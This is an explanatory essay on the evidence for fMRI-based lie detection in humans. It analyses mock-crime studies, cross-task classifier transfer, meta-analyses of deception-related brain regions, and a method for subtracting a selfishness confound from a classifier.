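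The team scanned 57 people and reported ring-or-watch results for 36. The test identified the stolen object for 25 of them, or 69%, although the replication paper puts the figure at 71%. Either way, it was well below the 86% to 90% of the earlier tests on new people. The 25 successes became the Validated Group, and the scoring software reached a verdict on the sabotage for 24 of them:

| | Flagged as lying about the sabotage | Cleared |
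|---|---|---|
| Mock-crime group (9 people) | 9 | 0 |
| No-crime group (15 people) | 10 | 5 |

The sensitivity was therefore 100% and the specificity 33%. Overall, 14 of the 24 verdicts were right, or 58%.

Passing the ring-or-watch test is also weaker evidence of validity than it sounds, since about half of the people who took it would pass by chance. Suppose the method worked for 14 of the 36 participants and did no better than chance for the other 22. It would be right about all 14 and, by luck, about 11 of the rest, which gives the 25 successes that the team found. Nearly half of the Validated Group would then have passed by luck. The earlier studies had much less of this problem, since by the same reasoning a score of 28 out of 31 would include only about three lucky passes.

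### What a positive result would be worth

Suppose the police use this test on 100 suspects, of whom 10 are guilty. With a sensitivity of 100%, it flags all 10. With a specificity of 33%, it clears about 30 of the 90 innocent people and flags the other 60. Only 10 of the 70 positive results are correct, so failing the test raises the probability that a suspect is guilty only slightly, from one in ten to one in seven.

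The result is worse if guilt is rarer. Farah and colleagues imagine giving the test to 100 truthful people and one liar. It would flag 68 people, 67 of them truthful.

The polygraph would do slightly better on the same 100 suspects, assuming Simpson's best estimate of 75% sensitivity and 65% specificity. It would flag seven or eight of the guilty and about 32 of the innocent, so a positive result would be right about one time in five. This comparison is rough because the estimate comes from other tasks and Simpson calls the polygraph's accuracy controversial.

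Kozel and colleagues accepted that the test was no use for showing a suspect's guilt, but argued that it could still help in "ruling out" suspects. If the test catches every liar, anyone it clears must be telling the truth. In the example above, all 30 people it cleared would be innocent, and the police could stop investigating them.

This argument depends on nine liars. The test caught all of them, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 66% to 100%. If the true sensitivity were 66%, then with a specificity of 33% the test would flag about two thirds of both guilty and innocent people, so its results would carry no information about guilt. One in ten of the suspects it cleared would be guilty, the same proportion as before the scan.

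The nine were also healthy, unmedicated volunteers. Farah and colleagues cite a study of criminal offenders with antisocial personality disorder, many of whom did not show the typical prefrontal response when told to lie. A test that relies on this response could miss such people, who are among those the police would most want to catch.

The specificity is just as uncertain. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 12% to 62%. If only one suspect in ten is guilty, as in the example, a positive result would be right about one time in nine at the bottom of that range, and between one time in four and one time in five at the top. Even at the top, most of the people flagged would be innocent.

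With so few participants, it is also uncertain whether the sabotage test could tell guilt from innocence at all. Kozel and colleagues describe the diagnostic ability of fMRI as better than chance. All five people the test cleared were innocent, but if five "innocent" verdicts were assigned at random among the 24 participants, all five would go to innocent people about 7% of the time. The result is therefore only suggestive evidence of a real ability.

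### Why the test accused so many innocent people

In their replication paper, Kozel and colleagues suggested that the results were poor because the signal may have been too weak. To save time in the scanner, they had left the control questions out of both the sabotage test and the ring-or-watch test that followed it, and they thought this had reduced the power to detect differences. They may be right, but the control questions had never been part of the comparison between lies and truths, so it is unclear how much leaving them out could have reduced that power.

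They also noted that participants took the ring-or-watch test last, when they may have been tired, and that nobody had offered them money to fool a researcher on it. Both could have lowered its accuracy. Another study suggests that a participant's attitude to the test matters. Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013) interrogated people in a scanner after a mock theft and found that brain activity during lies depended partly on whether they believed a lie detector was switched on. But the sabotage test came first, so fatigue from an earlier test can't explain its false accusations.

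A weak signal also doesn't explain the pattern of errors. The researchers may have scored the sabotage test like the theft test, by comparing the voxels active for the two topics. A noisier comparison should then have produced mistakes in both groups, but all ten mistakes were false accusations. If the method had misjudged guilty and innocent people equally often, all ten would have fallen on innocent people in only about one in 650 such studies. The method may instead have flagged anyone whose response to the sabotage questions passed a fixed level. A weaker signal should then have caused it to miss guilty people, but it missed none.

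A more plausible explanation is that the sabotage and the envelope were a badly matched pair. The ring and the watch are similar objects, and each participant could have taken either, so an innocent reason for one to produce more activity should apply about equally to the other. A question about destroying incriminating evidence is more serious than one about picking up an envelope, and is likely to hold anyone's attention better. Everyone also denied the sabotage and said they had picked up the envelope. If accusations or denials produce more prefrontal activity than harmless admissions, the test would tend to point to the sabotage whether or not the person had committed it. That would explain why it caught nearly all of the guilty but also accused many of the innocent.

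This problem would probably be worse with real suspects. Simpson quotes a warning from Grafton and colleagues that defendants hold back anger at being accused and are careful about what they say, whether or not they are lying. If the prefrontal response partly reflects self-control, an innocent person could fail the test because they are holding back anger at the accusation. The test flagged ten volunteers in the No-crime group even though they had little to be upset about.

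Memory could also account for the results. In the theft, people lied about an object they had handled, whereas the No-crime group lied about an envelope they had never touched. If the method mainly detected the memory of doing something, its results for these 15 people would have been no better than chance, and chance alone would flag ten or more of them about 15% of the time. People in the Mock-crime group remembered both events, but destroying and stealing the discs must have been more memorable, so the test would usually have pointed to the sabotage. But if the method detected lying itself as accurately as it had in the theft, it should have cleared about 13 of the 15 innocent people because they lied about the envelope, and it cleared only five.

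That comparison again assumes that the researchers scored the two topics against each other. If they scored only the sabotage questions, lying about the envelope would not have helped anyone look innocent, and might even have made them look guilty. Someone keeping up a false story about an envelope may be on guard for the whole session and respond more strongly to every question about that day. In that case, the 33% specificity would underestimate how often the test clears innocent suspects with nothing to hide.

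### Could a different threshold have saved it?

A detector that flags every guilty person and most innocent people seems to have its threshold set too low. Because its sensitivity is 100%, there might be some room to raise the threshold.

The ring-or-watch rule has no obvious threshold to raise, because it picks whichever object activates more voxels. This amounts to assuming that the two objects would produce equal activity if the person were lying about neither, which is reasonable for a ring and a watch. For an act of sabotage and an envelope, a fairer rule might count a lie about the sabotage only if the sabotage questions activated, say, 50 more voxels than the envelope questions.

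Whether a new threshold would work depends on how far the two groups' scores overlapped. If all nine guilty people had a larger difference than any innocent person, some threshold would separate the groups perfectly, and the low specificity would be a fault of calibration. If the ten innocent people the test flagged had scores mixed in with those of the guilty, clearing more of them would also clear some guilty people. The results, with 9 of 9 guilty people flagged and 5 of 15 innocent people cleared, are compatible with both possibilities. The new threshold would also need testing on people who weren't used to set it, because with only 24 participants it would be easy to find a cut-off that happened to suit them.

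### Were the two crimes simply different?

The method might also have failed because people use different parts of the brain to lie about the sabotage, which was a more elaborate act than taking a ring from a drawer. If so, activity in the regions that revealed lies about the theft should not have revealed lies about the discs.

The results do not fit this explanation well, because the test flagged all nine people who told those lies. The test failed because it also flagged most of the people who truthfully denied the sabotage. This is a failure of discriminant validity, which can happen even if every kind of lie produces the same brain response, as long as something other than lying also produces it.

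The test flagged 19 of the 24 people, so it would have caught most of the guilty whatever it was measuring. A detector that responded to any serious accusation would have caught them too. The nine correct verdicts are therefore not evidence that one signature of lying carried over from the theft to the sabotage.

The study cannot separate a response to lying from other responses to questions about the sabotage, because everyone who remembered sabotaging the discs also lied about it. An additional group that damaged the discs just as the Mock-crime group did, but was told to admit it in the scanner, could have helped. These people would have the same memories and face the same questions without lying about the sabotage. If the test flagged them as often as it flagged the liars, it would be detecting what they had done or what the questions were about. If it did not flag them, the evidence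 that it detects lying would be much stronger, although the researchers would still have to rule out that it was only detecting the difference between a denial and an admission.

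## Do different kinds of lie look alike in the brain?

Feng, Hung and Hsieh (2022), in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain*, tested cross-task transfer more directly than the sabotage study did. They trained classifiers on instructed lies and tested them on lies that participants chose to tell. The classifiers were right at most 58% of the time on the new task.

### From instructed lies to chosen lies

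To keep their classifiers from detecting effort instead of lying, Feng and colleagues tried to make some of the truths as hard as the lies. In their training task, a volunteer saw an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then a coloured figure, and then a statement about it. For a red triangle, the three conditions worked like this:

| Condition | Statement | What the volunteer had to do | Average success rate |
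|---|---|---|---|
| Easy truth | It is red | Agree | 95% |
| Difficult truth | Its complementary colour is green | Work it out and agree | 88% |
| Lie | It is red | Deny it | 85% |

The difference between 88% and 85% accuracy was not statistically significant, so the researchers treated the lies and the difficult truths as equally hard and trained their classifiers on those two conditions. But they matched the conditions only on accuracy, and two tasks can lead to the same number of errors while requiring different kinds of effort. Working out a complementary colour is not much like reversing an answer.

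In the test task, the volunteers decided when to lie. They saw figures, each with a statement that it had appeared in the training task, and half of these statements were true. Their goal was to deceive a computer without getting caught, although the computer made its accusations at random. These lies were about what people remembered, whereas the instructed lies were about a figure they had just seen. The stakes were low in both tasks, since everyone received the same $25.

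The researchers scanned 25 people and excluded four, leaving 21. To decide where in the brain to look, they used a "searchlight", which trains a separate classifier on a tiny sphere around each voxel in turn. They mapped how well each place distinguished lies from difficult truths, and subtracted a map of how well it distinguished difficult truths from easy ones. Three regions stood out: the right angular gyrus, towards the back of the parietal lobe; the right inferior frontal gyrus; and the left postcentral gyrus, which registers touch. This is how well classifiers trained on the instructed lies in each region did on the chosen ones:

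| Region | Tested on the same person | Tested on a person left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Right angular gyrus | 54% | 58% |
| Right inferior frontal gyrus | 56% | 56% |
| Left postcentral gyrus | 52% | 46% |

Feng and colleagues report that classifiers using activity in either the angular gyrus or the inferior frontal gyrus beat chance when trained and tested on the same person. Only those using the angular gyrus beat chance on new people.

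They chose the regions using the same 21 people, at a threshold that did not correct for the many places they had searched. This is a limited problem because they used only answers from the training task, so a region that passed by luck would tend to fail on the new task. The subtraction is a bigger weakness. A region that separated lies from difficult truths with 75% accuracy and difficult truths from easy ones with 60% could pass, even though it clearly responded to difficulty. The subtraction could also discard a region with a real signal of lying because it responded to difficulty as well. Feng and colleagues found that the two sets of regions overlapped heavily.

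### Why 58% counts as generalisation but not as a lie detector

Feng and colleagues call their result generalisation because classifiers trained only on instructed lies did better than chance on lies that participants chose to tell. The new task also had a different statement and many new figures.

The evidence that the scores are reliably above 50% is modest. The 58% score has a reported p-value of 0.015 and is compatible with true accuracies of roughly 52% to 64%. The evidence for the 54% score is weaker: judging by the reported spread between people, it would probably not stay significant after correcting for testing three regions, and about a third of the volunteers would have had scores of 50% or less.

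Even the best score would be of little use to an investigator. If one suspect in ten were lying and the test were right 58% of the time for both liars and truth-tellers, a positive result would raise the probability of lying only from 10% to about 13%. Accuracy for a single answer may be lower, because although the abstract describes classifying individual trials, the methods suggest that each image pooled a person's lies or truths over several minutes of scanning. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers were "far from perfect" and that their tasks may be too simple a model of deception. They argue that a drop from the 88% reported by Davatzikos and colleagues is expected when a classifier is applied to a new task.

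Instructed and chosen lies might share a strong brain signature despite the low score. In the training task, the lies came with a simple statement such as "red" and the difficult truths with a more complicated one. A classifier could therefore have learned to distinguish reading one word from working out a puzzle, which would be useless in the new task, where the statement never changed. The paper's description also suggests that the training statements always fitted the figure. If so, participants always lied by denying the statement and told the truth by agreeing with it, as in the two-card game. In the new task half the figures were unfamiliar, so a lie could be a denial or an agreement. A classifier that had learned to tell denials from agreements might therefore have performed poorly too.

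It is also unclear whether the signal that transferred reflected lying. In both tasks, a liar had to reverse the answer that came naturally, which creates a conflict between two responses. Such conflict can produce a transferable signal without lying. *Multiple partially overlapping neural modules orchestrate conflict processing* (2026) reports training classifiers to detect conflict in a change-detection task and testing them on a version of the Stroop task, in which the meaning of a colour word can clash with the colour of its letters. The conflict signal partly transferred in both directions. That experiment tracked brain activity over fractions of a second, so it does not show that conflict produced the signal in the angular gyrus, but it makes conflict a serious alternative explanation.

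Feng and colleagues suggest another possibility. The angular gyrus is one of the brain regions that process meaning, and they propose that it can distinguish instructed lies from instructed truths because the two are different concepts to the people carrying them out. A volunteer who thinks "now I'm going to lie" may have the same concept in mind whether or not they were told to lie. This would be a real similarity between the two tasks, but it would depend on people thinking of what they are doing as lying. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to reverse their answers in a game that never mentions lies. If the classifier flagged those answers too, it would probably be detecting the reversal and not the idea of lying. Lee and colleagues found that much of the predictive power of their deception classifiers came from processes other than deception.

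### Rehearsed lies and lies told under suspicion

A detector would have to recognise other kinds of lie besides instructed and chosen ones. Other experiments have compared kinds of lie directly, but they measured which brain regions were more active, not whether a classifier trained on one kind could detect another.

In *Neural correlates of different types of deception* (2003), Ganis, Kosslyn and colleagues compared lies memorised as part of a coherent story with isolated lies made up on the spot. The rehearsed lies produced more activity in the right anterior frontal cortex, while the spontaneous ones produced more in the anterior cingulate and in visual areas at the back of the brain. Both kinds produced more activity than telling the truth did in several areas, including the anterior prefrontal cortex on both sides and the parahippocampal gyrus, which is involved in memory. Ganis and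 colleagues concluded that different types of deception depend, at least in part, on distinct neural networks.

We can't tell from this comparison whether rehearsal or the story made the difference, because the lies differed in both ways. But a rehearsal effect would matter for lie detection, because the anterior cingulate was one of the three regions that Kozel and colleagues used to identify stolen objects. If it responds less to rehearsed lies, a suspect who has spent months repeating a false alibi could be harder to catch than a volunteer who learned of the theft an hour ago.

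The subject of the lie also seems to matter. *Neural correlates of deception* describes an experiment in which people lied about past experiences and about opinions. Deception involved frontal and parietal regions, but activity in the right temporal pole, the precuneus and the right amygdala depended on whether people were lying about experiences or opinions. Preparing to lie also activated different frontal and parietal areas from lying itself. A classifier could therefore fail on a new task just because the new images captured a different stage of the lie.

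In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013) kept the lies the same and varied whether people thought they could be caught. Each person stole a pair of earphones or a memory stick, then answered questions from a supposed polygraph expert while in the scanner. The researchers used fake electrodes and said the lie detector was on for half of each session and off for the other half. Nobody told the participants to lie, but they believed they could keep the object if the interrogator couldn't tell whether they had taken one.

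In the 17 people analysed, the right amygdala, the right inferior frontal gyrus and the left posterior cingulate cortex were more active for lies than for truths. Whether people thought the lie detector was on made no significant difference in these regions. It did make a significant difference in the right hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus, where lies produced more activity than truths only when people thought the detector was on. It also did in the left temporal pole, where lies produced more activity than truths when people thought the detector was on, but less when they thought it was off.

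If the reversal is real, a classifier that relied on the temporal pole and was trained on people who feared detection would tend to label lies as truths and truths as lies in people who felt safe. The evidence is thin, because the group was small and the researchers did not correct their threshold for multiple comparisons. For the same reason, we shouldn't conclude that the risk of being caught has no effect on the other three regions. As in the other mock thefts, those regions could also have been responding to the salience of the stolen object.

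Later studies also suggest that context affects brain activity during deception. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* (2023) reports that activity in those two areas during dishonest decisions depended on whether people's reputation was at risk. *Loss contexts enhance dorsolateral prefrontal interpersonal neural synchrony* (2026) measured how closely two people's prefrontal activity moved together while one gave the other deceptive advice. The effect was stronger when the advice concerned losses, although the researchers had predicted it would be stronger for gains. These findings make it hard to predict how a detector built in one setting would perform in another.

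These findings don't rule out a shared signature. If every lie produced the same core pattern plus some activity specific to the occasion, subtracting the activity for one kind of lie from that for another would cancel the core pattern and still show differences.

### Deceiving someone with the truth

In the game used in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, a true message can count as deception if the sender expects the receiver not to believe it. The sender sees how much money each player would get from a blue option and from a red one, then sends a message saying which option is better for the receiver. The sender also predicts which option the receiver will choose, which shows whether the sender expected the message to be believed.

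The researchers scanned 34 people and excluded five, most for producing too few messages of one kind. Plain lies and deceptive truths both produced more activity than honest messages in the right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. This area is active when people think about what others believe. Both also increased activity in the precuneus and near the front of the right frontal lobe. Plain lies also increased activity in the anterior cingulate. Deceptive truths produced more activity than plain lies in regions including the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain.

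Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, repeated the experiment with 23 people. They again found more activity in the right temporoparietal junction for both forms of deception than for honest messages, and this time also found it on the left. Some other results did not replicate, including the activity near the front of the right frontal lobe. The direct comparison between the two forms of deception again showed more activity for deceptive truths in the left temporoparietal junction, but not in the right. Zheltyakova and colleagues suggest that different analysis software may explain the discrepancies.

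The repeated finding in the right temporoparietal junction is the best evidence in these comparisons that different forms of deception have something in common. The region responds to both false messages and deceptive true ones, so its activity can't simply reflect that a statement is false. But it may reflect thinking about the other player's beliefs, which people can do without deceiving anyone. Zheltyakova and colleagues found that the temporoparietal activity in their results fell within a map of the regions that respond when people consider someone's false belief. An honest negotiator who wonders whether the other side will believe an offer might show similar activity.

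The game's definition of deception is also doubtful in some cases. In one set of games, the same option was better for both players, so a sender who told the truth stood to lose money if the receiver did the opposite. Senders still expected the receiver to do the opposite after 32% of their true messages in those games, and the researchers classified all of these messages as deception. Some of these senders may just have expected the receiver not to trust them. The share was higher, 59%, when the players' interests conflicted, which suggests that many senders were using the truth strategically. But the "deceptive truths" in the scans probably included both attempts to deceive and honest messages that senders expected the receiver to distrust.

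The researchers could run a stricter test on the same data by training a classifier to distinguish plain lies from honest messages and then applying it to deceptive truths. If it labelled most of them as lies, that would be evidence that the two kinds of deception share a pattern of activity and not just a location.

### Regions that recur across studies

Researchers have also pooled published experiments to look for brain activity that different kinds of lie have in common. The usual method, activation likelihood estimation, starts with the coordinates of the activity peaks that each experiment reported. It spreads each peak over a small area to allow for uncertainty about its position, then finds places where peaks from different experiments cluster more than they would by chance.

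In 2014, Farah and colleagues applied this method to 321 peaks from 23 studies of lying. Peaks recurred in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the inferior parietal lobule, the anterior insula (a fold of cortex beneath the frontal lobe) and the medial superior frontal cortex. But no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

That variation could mean that different lies use different regions, but small studies would produce variation even if all lies used the same ones. If lying always activated a certain region and each study had a 50% chance of detecting it, we would expect only 11 or 12 of the 23 studies to report it. Farah and colleagues mention differences in tasks, scanners, numbers of trials and statistical thresholds as possible reasons for the inconsistency.

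In *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021) pooled 45 studies with 977 peaks and found seven clusters, in the insula and supramarginal gyrus on both sides and in parts of the frontal lobes. The supramarginal gyrus is part of the inferior parietal lobule, so this list is similar to the earlier one.

They then searched a large database of imaging experiments for other tasks and mental processes associated with these regions. The left insula was strongly associated with language and attention, and the right insula with attention and pain. The left superior frontal gyrus was associated with attention and working memory, and the task type most strongly linked to it was button pressing or finger tapping. Meier and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Christ and colleagues, in which 10 of 13 deception-related regions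 were associated with working memory, inhibition or task switching. Activity in one of these regions is therefore poor evidence of a lie, though the regions could still do something specific to lying.

The studies that Meier and colleagues pooled also varied widely, with tasks that included card games, mock crimes, feigned memory loss and broken promises. In some, the people in the scanner were not lying. In one of these they judged other people's lies, and in another they tested a logical rule by looking for cards that would falsify it. One pooled comparison combined dishonest and honest answers and compared them with a control condition. Agreement across such varied tasks might reflect something common to deception, but it could also reflect the attention and reasoning that most demanding tasks require.

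Brain activity during deception is less consistent across studies that use more lifelike tasks. In *What Deception Tasks Used in the Lab Really Do*, Delgado-Herrera, Reyes-Aguilar and Giordano (2021) sorted experiments by how closely they resembled deception in ordinary life. The more realistic tasks consistently activated only the right insula and the anterior cingulate on both sides, while the less realistic ones consistently activated more areas. Delgado-Herrera and colleagues suggest that natural deception may involve a wide range of brain mechanisms, whereas artificial tasks make more concentrated demands. If so, part of the agreement between laboratory studies may come from the artificial tasks they share. But the realistic tasks could also have shown fewer consistent areas because there were fewer studies of them or because those studies varied more.

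The meta-analysis *Does deception involve more cognitive control than truth-telling?* combined 32 papers on electrical recordings from the scalp, with 1,091 participants. It found that lying strengthened two brain responses associated with cognitive control, but these results, too, varied with the type of deception task.

### Why a shared region is not a shared pattern

Even if a meta-analysis found a region that was active in every kind of lie, the fine patterns within it could differ from one kind to another. In this invented example, the region has two voxels:

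| Answer | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Average | Voxel 1 − Voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in either task | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lie about a card | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Lie about a theft | 2 | 6 | 4 | −4 |

Both lies raise the region's average from 3 to 4, so the region would appear active in both experiments. A classifier trained on the card task could subtract voxel 2 from voxel 1 and label any result above 2 a lie. It would classify every answer about the cards correctly, but it would label every lie about the theft as the truth.

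Lies can also share a pattern that averaging hides. If lying changed the two voxels from 3 and 3 to 5 and 1 in both tasks, their average would stay at 3 and neither experiment would report a peak, but the same classifier would detect every lie in both. The meta-analyses therefore can't show whether lies share a pattern, even where their results are inconsistent.

Pooling also combines results from different people. If one study contributes a peak in the insula and another a peak in the parietal lobe, the pooled map will include both regions even if no individual liar activated them together. The map may therefore not show a pattern that occurs within one person's brain, which is what a detector needs.

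*Predicting honest behavior based on Eysenck personality traits and gender* (2025) describes more recent fMRI work by Guo and Yin, in which a network including the medial prefrontal cortex, the cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and the striatum helped to predict dishonesty across several tasks. This suggests that dishonest behaviour in different settings shares some neural correlates. But a brain measure of greed or caution could help predict how dishonest a person tends to be without helping to identify which of that person's statements are lies.

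## Telling deception apart from selfishness

People usually lie because they want something, so a lie detector may respond to that desire instead of the lie. In 2008, neuroscientists disagreed in print about how serious this kind of problem is.

*Detecting deception: the scope and limits*, a review by Kamila Sip and her colleagues, gave the pessimistic view. According to *Gender difference in spontaneous deception*, a later brain-imaging study, the review divided deception into three processes: thinking about what someone else believes, making a decision that involves risk and reward, and holding back a response. A job applicant who turns down a first salary offer may do all three without deceiving anyone. *Cognitive neuroscience of honesty and deception* (Jenkins, Zhu and Hsu, 2016) describes the review's two main objections. The first is that activity in regions linked to emotion, risk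 or thinking about other minds can't identify deception, because those regions are active in many other situations. The second is that researchers lacked laboratory tasks that captured real-life deception.

Sip and colleagues later added memory, reasoning and the effort of controlling anxiety to the list. They also cited their own 2012 experiment, in which the right inferior frontal gyrus was active while people decided whether to say something false, whether or not they then did so.

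Haynes (2008) replied in *Detecting deception from neuroimaging signals*, a letter subtitled "a data-driven perspective". As Jenkins and colleagues summarise the argument, researchers don't need a full account of how the brain produces lies in order to detect them, because any process involved in lying will do if it is selective and specific enough.

Pregnancy tests, an example from Lee and colleagues, show how both sides could be right. The test measures a hormone instead of pregnancy itself, and it works very well in the general population. But some cancers also raise the hormone, so the test does badly in a group that mixes pregnant women with such patients. Haynes's proposal needs a brain signal that works like the hormone, and Sip objects that too many honest people would also have the signal. To find out who is right, researchers have to test the classifier on people who are honest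 but resemble liars in other ways.

Jenkins and colleagues suggested looking for the components of a lie separately. If a stockbroker recommends a bad stock, researchers might scan for the knowledge that the stock is bad, the expectation of being caught, the discomfort of lying or the conflict between two answers. But a broker who admits that the stock is bad has the same knowledge, so each component would need its own comparison with honest behavior. Jenkins's two coauthors, Lusha Zhu and Ming Hsu, later helped build such a comparison for selfishness in the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues.

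### Two games with the same money

In both of the study's games, outlined earlier, a sender in the scanner advises a receiver who can't see the amounts of money but makes the choice. Option A might give the sender $10 and the receiver $7, while option B gives the sender $7 and the receiver $10. Only the messages differ:

| | Deception game | Control game |
|---|---|---|
| Message that favours the sender | "Option A will earn you more money than B" (false) | "I prefer that you choose option A" |
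| Message that favours the receiver | "Option B will earn you more money than A" (true) | "I prefer that you choose option B" |

The researchers told senders that receivers follow the message 78% of the time, so in both games the selfish message was the better way to get the money. Senders had no reason to build a reputation, because each message went to a different receiver, who would never learn whether it was true. One choice from each game counted towards the sender's pay.

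Each sender made 46 choices per game, with the same amounts in both games. In 40 choices, the two players' interests conflicted. In the other six, one option was better for both players, which let the researchers check that people were paying attention. The team scanned 40 people at Peking University, with an average age of about 21, and excluded seven who made nearly the same choice every time in at least one game, leaving 33.

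The senders treated lying as more than selfishness. They chose the selfish message 61.9% of the time in the control game but only 54.6% of the time when it was a lie. People who lied more were not reliably more selfish in the control game (the correlation was 0.28 and not statistically significant).

In the control game, a sender may send "I prefer that you choose option B" out of politeness while hoping for A. The generous message would then be the insincere one, so a classifier that detected insincerity should flag generous messages, while one that detected selfishness should flag selfish ones.

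Earlier researchers had tried to account for self-interest statistically. *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* compared lies with truths while controlling for the amount of money involved, and found more activity for lies in the medial and left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in the insula. This adjustment is useful but doesn't fully capture self-interest, because the same $10 can tempt someone on one trial and not on the next. The control game instead records which choices were selfish.

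Researchers also had reason to expect that a scan could detect selfishness. *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies* reports that a classifier using activity patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex was 98.6% accurate at telling opportunities to lie for oneself from opportunities to lie for someone else.

### The classifier also detected selfish choices

Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on the deception game, using activity across the whole brain from 32 people at a time and testing it on the person left out. They then applied the same classifier, without retraining, to the left-out person's choices in the control game, where nobody was lying:

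| What the classifier had to separate | Averaged images (accuracy) | Single choices (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and truths in the deception game | 78.8% | 56.6% |
| Selfish and generous choices in the control game | 69.7% | 55.4% |

The higher figures come from an easier test, in which the classifier only had to match each of a person's two averaged images to its condition. It did this correctly for 26 of the 33 people in the deception game. For single choices, the AUC of 56.6% is better than chance but very weak.

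The control game contained no lies, yet the classifier correctly picked out the selfish image for 23 of the 33 people, compared with 26 in the deception game. Neither difference in the table was statistically significant. With so few people, the true gap could still be sizeable, so the result doesn't show that the classifier detected selfishness as well as lying. However, the single-choice scores were reliably higher for selfish messages than for generous ones, which is enough to show that the classifier lacked discriminant validity.

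The team also tested whether the classifier could separate lies in the deception game from selfish choices in the control game, where participants could seek the same money honestly. It performed at chance, although it could distinguish lies from generous truths.

Lying and selfishness may share a process that belongs to both, such as the feeling of breaking a social norm. The paper lists arousal from norm violation among the things the two games may have in common. The overlap would then be part of lying itself rather than a side effect of the game's design, but it still wouldn't help an investigator work out which of two suspects is lying when both want the money.

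### How to subtract a confound

Although the classifier failed, its training data may still have contained a signal of deception. The classifier may have relied on a mixture of signals from deception and selfishness, in which case removing the selfishness signal could leave a useful measure of deception.

The classifier scores a brain image *x* by computing the weighted sum *b* · *x*, where *b* is its list of voxel weights. The researchers want this score to be unrelated to selfishness in the control game. To measure the relationship, we can code each selfish choice as *y* = 1 and each generous one as *y* = −1, then shift the choices and the voxel readings so that each averages zero. The covariance between the scores and the choices is then the average of *y* × (*b* · *x*) over all the choices.

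Since *b* is the same for every choice, we can take it outside the average:

average of *y*(*b* · *x*) = *b* · (average of *yx*) = *b* · *C*

*C* is another list with one number per voxel, each showing how strongly that voxel's activity rises with selfish choices in the control game. The product *b* · *C* measures how much the classifier's weights overlap with this pattern. If it is positive, selfish choices tend to get higher "lie" scores.

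To remove the overlap, subtract some multiple *k* of *C* from the weights, and choose *k* so that the new overlap is zero:

(*b* − *kC*) · *C* = *b* · *C* − *k*(*C* · *C*) = 0, so *k* = (*b* · *C*) / (*C* · *C*)

Suppose there are two voxels, with *b* = (3, 4) and *C* = (1, 1). The overlap is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7, and *C* · *C* is 2, so *k* is 3.5. The corrected weights are (3 − 3.5, 4 − 3.5) = (−0.5, 0.5), and their overlap with *C* is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

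Now suppose that selfishness raises both voxels by 1 and that lying raises voxel B by 1 more:

| Choice | Voxel A | Voxel B | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish preference | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Selfish lie | 1 | 2 | 11 | 0.5 |

With the original weights, a threshold halfway between the truth and the lie would be 5.5, and the selfish preference would count as a lie. With the corrected weights, the halfway point is 0.25, and only the lie exceeds it. The corrected scores are smaller, but lowering the threshold compensates for this unless the remaining signal is small compared with the noise in the scan.

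The correction can also erase a real signal of lying. If lying produced the same pattern as selfishness, only stronger, the original weights might be (3, 3). These point in the same direction as *C*, so the subtraction would leave (0, 0). A classifier that stops working after the correction has lost everything it shared with the control game, which may include some of the brain's response to lying.

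### Why the subtraction has to be larger

With real data, researchers must estimate *C* from noisy scans of the training group, and an error in the estimate leaves some of the overlap in place. Suppose the true *C* is (1, 1), but the training group gives either (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability. These estimates are right on average. But the first leads to corrected weights of (0, 4), which still overlap with the true *C* by 4, and the second leads to (3, 0), which overlap by 3. On average, half of the original overlap of 7 remains.

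Lee and colleagues therefore multiply the subtraction by a factor ω (omega), which usually has to be greater than 1:

corrected weights = *b* − ω × [(*b* · *C*) / (*C* · *C*)] × *C*

In the example, doubling the subtraction gives weights of (−3, 4) or (3, −4), with overlaps of 1 and −1, which average to zero. The researchers set ω by cross-validation, looking for the value at which the classifier could no longer predict selfish choices in people it had not been trained on. They call the whole procedure dual-goal tuning because the classifier must predict lies but fail on the control game.

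They compared it with three other corrections. The most obvious was to discard every voxel that responded to selfish choices. Discarding only the voxels that responded most clearly hardly changed anything, and discarding more removed the confound but also much of the ability to detect lies. This can happen because, as in the two-voxel example, both voxels respond to selfishness and would be discarded, even though the difference between them identifies the lie.

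Another method added all the control choices to the training data as extra examples of truth. This improves the classifier's threshold, but selfish choices can still score higher than generous ones. The last method paired choices that had the same payoffs in the two games, then statistically removed the variation in lying that selfish behaviour could explain. Even if this separates the two behaviours well, it fails if the same brain activity reflects both. Both methods reduced the confound only by making the classifier less accurate on lies.

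### What remained after the correction

Dual-goal tuning did much better when the researchers tested it on people left out of training:

| Test on single choices | Original classifier | Corrected classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lies against truths (AUC) | 56.6% | 56.0% |
| Correlation of scores with selfish choices in the control game | 0.084 | −0.007 |
| Lies against selfish choices (AUC) | Chance | 53.3% |

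The method was designed to produce a near-zero correlation, so finding one mainly shows that the subtraction worked on new people. It might also only mean that the study was too small to detect a relationship. The bottom row is more informative because it shows that the corrected classifier could separate lies from selfish choices. It did so at a rate unlikely to be chance (p = 0.018) and significantly better than each of the alternatives. It also succeeded when the team used averaged images, and again none of the alternatives the team tried there did.

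An AUC of 53.3% is too close to chance to be useful for judging a suspect. It is more useful as evidence that the brain responds differently to lying, but that evidence is still modest. The researchers compared five classifiers on the same 33 people, and a p-value of 0.018 would not survive a strict correction for five tests. The result is more credible because the classifier that succeeded was the one they had built for this purpose, and the only one that had eliminated the overlap.

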